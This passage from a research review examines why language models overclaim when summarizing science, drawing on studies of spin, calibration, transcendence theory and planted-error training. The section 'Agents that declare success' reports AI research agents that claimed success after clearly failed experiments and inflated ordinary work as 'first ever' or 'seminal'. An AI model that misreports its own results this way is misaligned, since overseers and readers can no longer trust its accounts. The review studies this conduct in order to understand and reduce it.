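The best model, o1, judged 92% of the trials correctly from their conclusions and 97% from the title and abstract. It misjudged ten failed trials from their conclusions but got them right from the title and abstract. Six of those conclusions did not mention the primary outcome, one reported a benefit in a subgroup, and one mixed primary and secondary outcomes without saying which was which. The other two said clearly which treatment did better, but o1 mistook the control treatment for the new one.

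Eight of the ten flags pointed to questionable reporting. But those eight are less than 8% of the 104 failed trials in the sample, and surveys of null trials find spin in about half, so the method probably misses most spin. It would not catch authors who admit that the primary outcome was null and then recommend the treatment anyway.

In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) gave the same 250 trials to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025. The models were right about whether a trial succeeded 96% to 97% of the time. The researchers then edited each abstract to reverse its primary result, and the models followed the edited version in 96% to 99% of trials, so it is unlikely that they were just remembering the published results. When the models saw only a paper's identifier,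 they were right 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 58% for calling every trial a success.

But the edits changed both the results and the conclusions of every abstract, so the models could have succeeded by reading either one alone. To test whether models resist spin, researchers would need to reverse the results and leave the favourable conclusion in place.

Smaller models have more trouble with the details. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) tested four open models with up to 8 billion parameters on whether a reported outcome matched the planned one. When three of them voted, they found 79% of the true matches, and 76% of the pairs they called matches were correct. Telling the models to reject partly reported outcomes helped some of them, but Llama 3 8B became so strict that it found only 33% of the matches, down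 from 58%. Simply asking a model to be stricter may make it reject good reporting too.

More encouragingly, *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) concluded that leading models were accurate enough to trust in reviewing research on microbes and cancer. The errors came mostly from smaller models and were usually misreadings rather than inventions. The researchers think they reduced mistakes by giving the models structured templates and explicit criteria. Models seem to do better when the task requires specific checks, as with looking for spin first.

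### Summaries that broaden the claim

A model can also overclaim when its source does not. For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models between January 2024 and March 2025. The models summarized 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*.

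The study coded a text as broad if its conclusions contained any of three features. The first was a generic claim, which describes a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most". The second was the present tense, as when "did not result in" becomes "does not increase". The third was a recommendation, such as advising doctors to consider a diet for their patients.

One of the original texts reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B generated text that described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the dose, the duration and the comparison with placebo.

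The table shows how often the 100 medical abstracts and the models' summaries of them contained a broad claim. The accuracy prompt included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
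| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Newer models often did worse than older ones from the same developer, though ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science, partly because none of its versions differed significantly from the original texts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet made broad claims almost exactly as often as ChatGPT-4.5. Their differences from the originals had P values of .064 and .047 respectively, which are too close to justify calling one model faithful and the other biased. The evidence for Claude is stronger for its two older versions.

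The accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. A general request for accuracy is therefore not a dependable remedy. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable words more often, worked better. The odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

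Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ clearly from the articles. The result varied widely between models, with an odds ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo and 29 for DeepSeek.

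The paper's abstract overstates the odds ratio of 4.85 by describing it as "nearly five times more likely". When an outcome is common, an odds ratio is larger than the ratio of the percentages. For example, LLaMA 3.3 70B had an odds ratio of 39 against the original abstracts, but its rate of 89% was only about four and a half times their 20%.

The experts are also a demanding comparison, because they write for other doctors. University press officers exaggerate about a third of the time or more, so they might have done no better than the models.

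All these results measure faithfulness to the source text. Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the source's claims were justified, so a model that copied a spun conclusion word for word would get a perfect score. Changing "screening reduced deaths" to "screening reduces deaths" would count as overgeneralising, even if a dozen trials supported the broader claim. Some of the changes they counted were no larger than that. The findings show that many models drop limits stated in the source, but we can't calculate from these findings how often the summaries went beyond the evidence.

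A later study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli et al., 2026), suggests that models treat broad claims as normal. It showed 432 people and two 2025 models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, short research conclusions such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". On five-point scales of how widely generic claims like this one apply, psychologists and biomedical researchers gave ratings 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave ratings 0.25 and 0.53 points higher than laypeople did, and they rated the claims 1.05 and 0.69 points more credible.

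When asked how best to word a significant finding with a medium effect, only 6% of people chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", but ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time. One of its responses gave the reason that hedging can "dilute the message" for non-experts. DeepSeek usually chose "This study suggests", as most people did. This difference shows that a language model need not favor overconfident wording. However, the figures for each model come from 50 repeated runs, so they describe these two products and not models in general.

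### Agents that declare success

Models now also run experiments and report on them, so they can overclaim about their own work. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents carry out machine learning research from idea to finished paper, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three attempts failed, and a conference for AI-written research accepted the paper from the fourth.

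The agents repeatedly reported success after experiments that had clearly failed. When writing papers, they described ordinary work as the "first ever" in its field or as a "seminal" contribution. In one case, they still tested a hypothesis even though the baseline performed 95% below its established level, which made any comparison meaningless.

Part of the problem was that agents relied on summaries written by other agents. Trehan and Chopra found that the evaluation step used these summaries instead of the raw logs, so an optimistic summary early on could distort every later step. Spin spreads in a similar way from an abstract to a press release and then to the news. Trehan and Chopra recommend making the evaluator read the original data.

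Four attempts are too few to estimate how often this happens, and Trehan and Chopra did not measure it systematically. The models date from 2025, and newer agents may do better. But these failures differ from those in the earlier experiments because no human author had spun the results, so the agents could not have copied the overclaims from a source they were reading.

### Evidence that the overclaiming comes from pretraining

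The simplest explanation is that models learn to overclaim from the text they are trained on. The high rate of spin in reports of null trials makes this likely, and Thelwall adds that models may see many abstracts without the more cautious discussion sections. Spin also swayed all 22 models, which fits this explanation because developers use overlapping collections of text.

But the same result would appear if all developers used similar post-training. The biomedical models in Yun and colleagues' study provide a rough test, because their developers had adapted them with medical material. If exposure to medical writing were the main cause, these models should be more susceptible to spin than the other open models, but their benefit ratings rose slightly less with spin (3.41 points, compared with 3.61). This is only weak evidence against exposure as the main cause, because the models differed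 in many other ways.

LLaMA 3.3 70B made broad claims in 89% of its summaries when only 20% of the originals had them, which is also hard to explain as copying the style of abstracts. It could have learned the habit from textbooks, encyclopedias or news stories, which often state findings as general facts. As the persona hypothesis suggests, the training text may contain writing with many levels of care, and a request for a summary may lead the model to imitate less careful writing.

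Gaps in the training data may also contribute to overclaiming. Trehan and Chopra quote two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who found models too confident in the power of existing methods. This did not surprise Sawhney and Sellke, because mathematicians rarely publish explanations of why an obvious approach fails. Failed experiments are similarly scarce in the scientific literature, so models have few honest reports of failure to learn from.

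### Evidence that it comes from post-training

Post-training often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer confident answers, the language model will learn to sound confident.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that in the human comparisons developers use for training, people were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models gave higher scores to answers with a high confidence rating attached. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model tested scored a direct wrong answer higher than an uncertain wrong one. When the right answer expressed uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy at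 choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%.

The finished models behave as we would expect from such training. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to express their certainty when answering multiple-choice questions. The models expressed certainty in 20% of their answers and doubt in 14%, and 47% of the answers that sounded certain were wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time, so a hedge is a useful warning, but answers without one are still often wrong.

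Comparing a model before and after post-training helps show whether post-training causes this. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) makes this comparison for six open models, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It measures the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 70% of them are correct, the error for that group is 20 percentage points.

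| Model | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Post-training made the models slightly more accurate but much worse calibrated. Their average calibration error rose from about 6 points to 19, and to 22 when the researchers used the chat format people normally use. The increase ranged from about 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 36 for Gemma 3 4B, so it must depend on the model and on how developers train it. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) also found that the base version of Llama 2 was well calibrated, and that the chat version was more sensitive to how a question was phrased.

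Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models reported higher confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared as a user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. This could help explain why research agents overrate their own results, although nobody has tested that connection.

Base models compare less favourably when they have to state their confidence as a percentage. Their average calibration error was 39 points, and it rose to 61 after post-training in the chat format, so most of the final error was there before post-training. These figures are hard to interpret because the models had to rate all four options for each question, three of them wrong, and base models are not good at following instructions. Still, a base model with well-calibrated probabilities may be unable to express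 them.

These are also tests of factual knowledge. Good calibration on them doesn't show that a base model would avoid spin, because a model can be well calibrated to a corpus that contains spin.

Post-training can make answers less reliable even without human ratings. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the models' replies in 1,617 conversations in a warmer style while keeping their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on the rewritten replies. The warm models' error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. When users mentioned a false belief, the warm models' error rates were 11 points higher than the originals'.

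Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on cold, direct replies to the same conversations, and those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept nearly all of their general knowledge and mathematical ability. The extra errors therefore came from the warm style, not from further training itself. This is good causal evidence, but the researchers measured wrong answers to questions, not exaggerated accounts of research. The experiment shows that a change of tone can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't establish that this is why any commercial model overclaims.

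### What finished models cannot tell us

Most of the experiments on research claims used finished models, whose behaviour reflects their corpus, their post-training, any hidden instructions from the developer and the settings used to generate text. Models differ in all of these at once. LLaMA 3.3 70B made more broad claims than LLaMA 2 70B, but Meta had changed both the training data and the post-training between the two, so the comparison can't be used to separate the effects of those changes.

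Trehan and Chopra suspect that human feedback made their agents enthusiastic. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that it may also lead models to write broad summaries, though they mention biases in the training text as well. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither pair of researchers tested them. There is stronger evidence that post-training affects confidence, one part of epistemic care, because researchers have compared the same models before and after it. It is still unclear whether post-training also causes problems with spin and scope.

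A similar comparison for spin would be fairly easy. Researchers could give a base model and its post-trained version the methods and results of a null trial, then measure the probability each assigns to a spun conclusion and to a neutral one. The base model would not need to follow instructions. If it already favoured the spun conclusion, post-training could not be the only cause. If the preference appeared only after post-training, developers could concentrate on the ratings and rewards. To show that spin in the corpus was responsible, however, researchers would have to change the corpus and retrain the model.

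## When a model that imitates can do better than its sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that a model that only learns to predict what people write can do better than the most careful of them if they make different mistakes. But authors share the habit of spin, so the same mathematics implies that a model could spin more often than they do.

### Why perfect imitation only matches the average

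Zhang and colleagues imagine several experts who answer the same questions. Each answer earns a reward, and experts are judged by their average reward. A model trained on their answers achieves "transcendence" if its average reward is higher than the best expert's.

In this setting, a randomly chosen expert answers each question in the training data. The model has unlimited data and can learn any pattern, so minimising cross-entropy gives it exactly the experts' frequencies. If expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability fᵢ(y|x), then with *k* experts the model learns the average:

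f(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)] / k

Suppose the model then samples from this distribution, giving each answer as often as the experts do. Its expected reward R is the average of theirs:

R(f) = [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)] / k

Sampling from a model that imitates several authors is like asking one of them at random each time. If three authors write careful conclusions 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, the model will write them 50% of the time, however much of their text it is trained on. The model's rate is an average of theirs, so it cannot be higher than the most careful author's.

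### How a low temperature acts as a vote

Developers can change how a model picks from the distribution it has learned. The usual method raises each probability *p* to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. As T approaches 0, the model always gives its most probable answer, which here is the answer with the most support among the experts. (Zhang and colleagues' proofs use a slightly different formula with the same limit.)

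Suppose two experts each give the right answer 40% of the time. Otherwise, one gives wrong answer A and the other gives wrong answer B. The model learns to give the right answer 40% of the time, and A and B 30% each. At a temperature near 0, it always gives the most likely answer, which is the right one. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, but the right answer only has to be more likely than each wrong answer.

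If both experts had made the same mistake, A would have 60% of the probability. At a low temperature, the model would then always give the wrong answer, A, and do worse than either expert.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a model beats its best expert at low enough temperatures exactly when always choosing the experts' most common answer would too. They give two cases where this is certain: a single expert who sometimes answers at random and otherwise gives the best answer, and a group of experts who each know one field and guess at random outside it. In both cases the errors are spread evenly over the possible answers, so no wrong answer is more common than the right one.

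### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training small language models on records of human games from Lichess, an online chess site. They trained each model only on games by players below a maximum rating of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data contained the moves and results, but not the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

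At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. They outperformed their sources only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players.

Much of the gain came from a small number of positions. The researchers analysed 100 games by the first model and found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this if weaker players usually play reasonable moves and blunder in different ways.

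Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve because its sources were too similar. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. Players in the higher-rated dataset did vary less in their moves in common positions. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models, and the comparison leaves out most middle-game positions because they were too rare.

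The experiment shows that a model can remove its sources' errors. Zhang and colleagues point out that the result is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

### Three routes past the sources

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe averaging out errors as one of three ways a model can do better than all of its sources. They tested all three with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and things, so that the models could not already know the answers.

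Averaging works when the sources' errors are independent. With 100 sources that each had 20% of the facts right, a model that always gave its most probable answer was right more than 80% of the time. For a typical fact, about 20 sources gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. When the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

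A model can also rely on the better source for each question. This can work even when non-experts share a misconception, if people write more about the subjects they know. Suppose one writer is right about 90% of heart trials and 30% of cancer trials, and another is the reverse. If they write equally about both, a model that samples at a temperature of 1 will be right 60% of the time, the same as each writer. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, the model will be right 78% of the time (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%).

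Abreu and colleagues proved that, with two sources *a* and *b*, a model sampling at T = 1 can beat both only if

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

Here *r* is a source's expected reward on a question, *g* is the share of the text on that question that the source wrote, and E is the average over questions. So the source that does better on a question must tend to write more about it. In the experiments, models became almost perfectly accurate even when each source knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough sources and they mostly wrote about what they knew.

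Finally, a model can combine knowledge from different sources when no single source has the answer. For example, working out which award a film's writer won might take one source that identifies the writer and another that lists the award. The facts must fit together in a way the model can learn, and the training data must contain enough examples of such combinations. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of questions of this kind correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. When it named the intermediate person or thing first, it answered over 60% correctly.

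### What a vote does to spin

Boutron and colleagues found spin in 58% of the abstract conclusions of null trials. Suppose that a model has learned this rate exactly, and treat each conclusion as a choice between a spun version and an unspun one. The share of spun conclusions it produces is then:

0.58^(1/T) / [0.58^(1/T) + 0.42^(1/T)]

At T = 0.5, this is 0.336 / (0.336 + 0.176), or about 66%. At T = 0.1, it is 96%. If less than half of the corpus is spun, the same rule reduces spin instead. The table gives the same figures for both ends of the survey's confidence interval and for the lower rate in cardiology.

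| Conclusions with spin in the corpus | At T = 0.5 | At T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 27% (cardiology) | 12% | Under 0.01% |
| 46% (lower end of the interval) | 42% | 17% |
| 58% (survey estimate) | 66% | 96% |
| 70% (upper end of the interval) | 84% | Over 99.9% |

The confidence interval includes 50%, so the survey does not show whether a low temperature would add or remove spin. A low temperature would widen a fairly small difference in the corpus, between 46% and 58%, to one between 17% and 96%.

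Real models choose one token at a time, which can change the result. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that applying a low temperature at each step is different from applying it to whole texts. Suppose that the corpus has one unspun conclusion with a probability of 42% and two spun ones with 29% each, and that only the spun ones share a first word. That word has a probability of 58%, so a model that samples one word at a time at T = 0.1 produces spin 96% of the time. If the same temperature were applied to whole conclusions, the model would choose the unspun one 95% of the time, because it is more probable than either spun one.

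A model can therefore favor the right answer even when most of its training text is wrong, provided the errors vary. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small models trained on planted errors. With ten competing false rules, the right answer was more probable than a wrong one in 90% of pairs, although it had only 39% of the total probability. Spin takes many forms, which might weaken its influence on a model in the same way, but authors also repeat stock phrases such as "at least as effective", which might strengthen it. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger.

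This may also help explain why Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad claims at a temperature of 0, even though some models made such claims in most of their summaries. They counted a summary as broad if it contained at least one broad claim. If each of five sentences has a 20% chance of being broad, about 67% of summaries will contain at least one broad sentence. Broad wording is still the less likely choice in each sentence, so a lower temperature would make it rarer.

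Favouring probable text works well in some other fields. Karan and Du sampled whole texts from base models, favouring the more probable ones, and nearly matched the results of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, attribute such gains to selecting texts to which the base model already assigns high probability. That helps when the most probable solution is usually correct, but the most probable conclusion for a trial with a null result may be one that spins the result.

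### Whether careful reviewers can help

The corpus also contains writing by statisticians and systematic reviewers, who may describe the same trials with less spin. If they never used spin and trial authors used it in 58% of their conclusions, statisticians and reviewers would need to write about 14% of all the conclusions to bring the share with spin below one half. A low temperature would then start to favour conclusions without spin.

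Reaching 14% could be difficult. Every published trial has a report by its own authors, and press releases and news stories often repeat that report's claims. A reviewer, by contrast, may give the trial one line in a table. Each repeated claim counts as another vote but adds no independent judgement.

The prompt can change which writers the model imitates most. If a prompt resembles the opening of a systematic review, reviewers will have written most of the similar text in the corpus, so the model should imitate them more closely. That would make its claims more careful than those in the average text, which is the modest goal set out earlier.

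Doing better than the reviewers is harder. If they are more careful than trial authors on every trial, mixing in the authors' writing can only lower the model's expected reward at T = 1. The model could do better than both groups by choosing between them only if each group were better than the other at something. For example, a statistician might notice a changed primary outcome but miss an omitted side effect, while a clinician might do the opposite.

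A model could improve further on its sources by combining knowledge from them. For example, it might apply a rule about confidence intervals from a statistics textbook to a trial that no reviewer has discussed. Abreu and colleagues' results suggest that it should write down the intermediate steps, such as what the primary outcome was and which effects its confidence interval includes. This might partly explain why spin affected the ratings of Yun and colleagues' models less when the models checked for it before rating the treatment.

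### Calibration to the text and to the world

A model can be well calibrated about what people write without being well calibrated about whether it is true. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why training calibrates a model to what people write. They asked models each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.

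On trivia and mathematics questions, nearly all the base models tested were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. When a model gave the same answer in about 70% of its attempts at a question, that answer was right about 70% of the time. Larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones.

This calibration arises because cross-entropy pulls a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the same happens for the meanings of whole answers, as long as the model can easily predict which answers it is likely to give. Their argument depends only on which answers appear in the text. The answers in a trivia dataset are nearly always true, so calibration to the text looks the same as calibration to the world.

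A model that imitates its sources can be poorly calibrated when the people who wrote them share a mistake. Nakkiran and colleagues note that their theory does not cover TruthfulQA, because its questions target common misconceptions, so poor calibration on that benchmark would not contradict the theory.

Spin creates the same problem. Suppose the abstracts of 58 out of 100 null trials present the treatment as beneficial, but later, larger trials confirm a benefit for only 20 of the 100 treatments. A model that gives a 58% chance that an abstract will sound favourable is calibrated to the text, but it would be badly overconfident if it gave the treatment a 58% chance of working.

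A single model could get both numbers right, because its corpus may also include the later trials. To predict their results accurately, it would have to assign a probability near 20%. A model is therefore easier to calibrate to the world when its corpus records outcomes that the original authors could not influence, and when the developer asks it about those outcomes.

Lowering the temperature does not close this gap. At T = 0.1, the model in the earlier example would write spun conclusions 96% of the time. This would no longer match the rate in the text, and the model would have no more information about the treatments than before.

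### How far the assumptions hold

Zhang and colleagues assume a fixed reward. Chess has one because the rules decide who wins, but no such rules decide how careful a claim is. In the robotics survey, raters agreed only weakly on whether authors had been too enthusiastic, so a model might beat its best source according to one rater but not another. Raters who share the authors' optimism might even count a vote for spin as an improvement.

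The proof that sampling cannot beat the best expert also applies only to models that pick one answer. A model that reports its probabilities can do better. If one forecaster gives events a 30% chance, another gives them 70%, and the events happen half the time, the average forecast of 50% is better than either. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports a related benefit from combining several language models. On 94 questions whose answers became known after the models' training, two methods that learned how to combine forecasts beat every individual model, because the models made different errors.

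But models' errors may not differ enough for a simple vote to help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If the three models are equally good, averaging them removes only about 15% of the variance in their errors. With a correlation of 0.2, it would remove about 53%. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all three share equally, so a panel of models could still agree on a spun conclusion.

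Zhang and colleagues also assume that every expert is equally likely to answer each question. In medicine, the people who ran a trial usually write its abstract, and they have a stake in how it sounds. A new trial has no existing conclusions to vote on, so the model must rely on how authors described similar trials. The chess models still improved despite a similar problem, since most positions after about the fifteenth move were unique. But unlike chess players, who want to find the best move, trial authors may have reasons to make a null result sound better.

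Finally, the theory leaves out post-training, which can matter more than the corpus. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, analysed training on human preferences between pairs of answers. If a share *p* of raters prefers an answer, the ideal result of this training is a model that gives it a probability proportional to:

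(probability before training) × p^(1/β)

The setting β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point, and developers usually set it between 0.01 and 0.1. Values this low have the same effect as a low temperature, except that the raters are now the voters. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that were equally likely before training, then at β = 0.1 the model will give that answer 99.9999% of the time.

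Suppose a base model writes spun conclusions 58% of the time. Training with β = 0.1 would raise that rate to 91% if 55% of raters prefer the spun version, but lower it to 16% if only 45% do. A small majority of raters who prefer careful claims could therefore make the model more careful than the text it learned from, but Zhou and colleagues found that raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

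These figures describe the ideal end point, and real training may stop well short of it. Slocum and colleagues also note that strengthening the majority's preference can usefully remove noise when raters disagree at random. But if most raters prefer the same confident wording, strengthening that preference reinforces their shared bias.

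## Training experiments with planted errors

The voting theory implies that a model can filter out errors that differ from writer to writer but not errors that writers share. This is hard to test on real training text, because nobody has a full list of its errors, and shared errors may also differ from scattered ones in topic, style and frequency. Researchers therefore build artificial corpora and plant the errors themselves, so that they know the right answer to every question and can change the kind of error while keeping its frequency the same.

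### Random errors and a consistent false rule

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contained random mistakes, leading to an answer such as 2x + 11. In another, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 here.

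Krestnikov then measured how much probability each model gave to the right solution:

share = P(right) / [P(right) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrongₙ)]

The sum includes every wrong solution the error-generating program could have written, about 12 per problem for random errors. A model that copied the frequencies in the corpus would give half of the summed probability to the right solution and half to the wrong one it had seen, so it would score 50%. A score clearly above 50% means that training made the right solution more likely than its frequency in the corpus.

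| Model size (parameters) | Share, random errors | Share, one false rule | Pairwise test, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

The largest of these models gave more probability to the right answer than to random errors, but no model gave it more than the consistent false rule. Scores against the false rule were just below 50%, which doesn't show a preference for the rule, because its solutions were slightly shorter and shorter text tends to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the right answer's share was 47% to 49%.

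The low scores of the smallest models are also misleading, because these models gave some probability to solutions that never appeared in the corpus. Even on a similar corpus with no errors, a model with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64%, while one with 86 million scored 99.7%.

A medical trial usually has only one abstract, rather than a right and a wrong version. Krestnikov tested a situation closer to this, using a corpus in which each problem appeared with only one solution, either right or wrong. At 86 million parameters, the right answer's share was 59.4% against random errors and 50.1% against the false rule. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave similar results, about 55% to 57% against random errors and 49% to 51% against the false rule, so the preference did not grow with size.

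The frequency of errors also mattered much more when they followed a consistent rule than when they were random. With four random errors for every right solution in the corpus, the right solution had 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% that copying frequencies would give. But when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest models assigned the false solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs, and this rose to 90% of pairs when 80% of the solutions followed it. Spin appears in about 58% of abstract conclusions for null trials. If it behaves like a single false rule, training alone would not correct it and might favour it, though this is an inference from arithmetic to medical prose.

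### Why comparing pairs overstates the effect

Researchers usually test a model's preference by checking whether it gives the right answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. This works when there is only one wrong answer, but with several, the test can show a preference that doesn't exist. For example, if errors can take ten forms, a model with no preference between right and wrong gives 50% of the probability to the right answer and 5% to each wrong one, so the right answer is more probable in every comparison.

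At 86 million parameters, the model scored 37 points above chance on the pairwise test, about four times the 9 points Krestnikov found by counting all the wrong answers. For the smaller models, the pairwise test suggested a strong preference for the truth, but the full count showed none. The first version of the paper relied on the pairwise test. Replacing one false rule with two raised the smallest models' score on that test from 47% to 79%, but the right answer's total share stayed at 48%, and Krestnikov withdrew the original interpretation.

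Splitting errors among different wrong answers can still help, as the voting theory predicts. When the 86-million-parameter models always output their most probable next token, those trained on random errors solved 53% of new problems, compared with 36% for those trained on the false rule.

### Wrong answers that the model can predict

Spin takes several recognisable forms, so it is neither random nor a single rule. One of Krestnikov's experiments has a similar structure. The corpus contained ten possible changes to a multiplication. The last digit of one number in the problem determined which change appeared in a wrong solution, but not whether the solution was wrong.

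The models could learn this pattern, which lowered the right answer's share to 43% to 45%, compared with 55% to 57% for random errors scored against the same set of wrong answers. When the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, which was harder to learn, the share was about 48% to 49%. When the pattern was too complicated for the models to learn, the result was similar to that for random errors. Variety therefore helped only when the models could not predict the error.

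This does not prove that the models came to favour the wrong answers. The right answer was still more probable than the wrong answer the pattern selected, by about 65% to 35% in one model. The right answer's lower total share might mean only that the models were less sure how to do the multiplication. The corpora with random and predictable errors also contained different problems, so one may have been harder to learn from.

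This is probably the closest of these experiments to spin, although applying it to medicine is again an inference. The kind of spin often depends on results that appear in the same abstract. Authors can lead with a secondary outcome if it was significant, or with a subgroup if only that subgroup improved. A model can learn these connections, so the many forms of spin may offer less protection than the same number of random mistakes would.

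However, models did favor the right answer over one consistent wrong rule, which added the same amount to the first multiplication in every wrong solution and left the remaining steps correct. The right answer's share was 63% at 3.5 million parameters and 56% at 86 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so we don't know which features of a shared error allow a model to filter it out.

Adding checks may also help. When problems with a false rule included steps that checked the answer with another kind of mathematics, the largest models preferred the right solution in 60.5% of pairs, compared with 51.4% without the checks. Krestnikov used only the pairwise test here, and the gain may be overstated. Text that compares a trial's conclusion with its registry entry or a later trial might similarly reduce spin, but Krestnikov did not test that.

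These results come from a single author, who used mostly mathematical corpora and models much smaller than commercial ones. Most of the tests on models with a billion parameters or more had only two runs. Krestnikov also changed names in Wikipedia paragraphs, for example always replacing "France" with "Japan", and the models did not favour the true version there either. But replacing a country's name is very different from wording a conclusion too optimistically.

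### Truthful and untruthful personas

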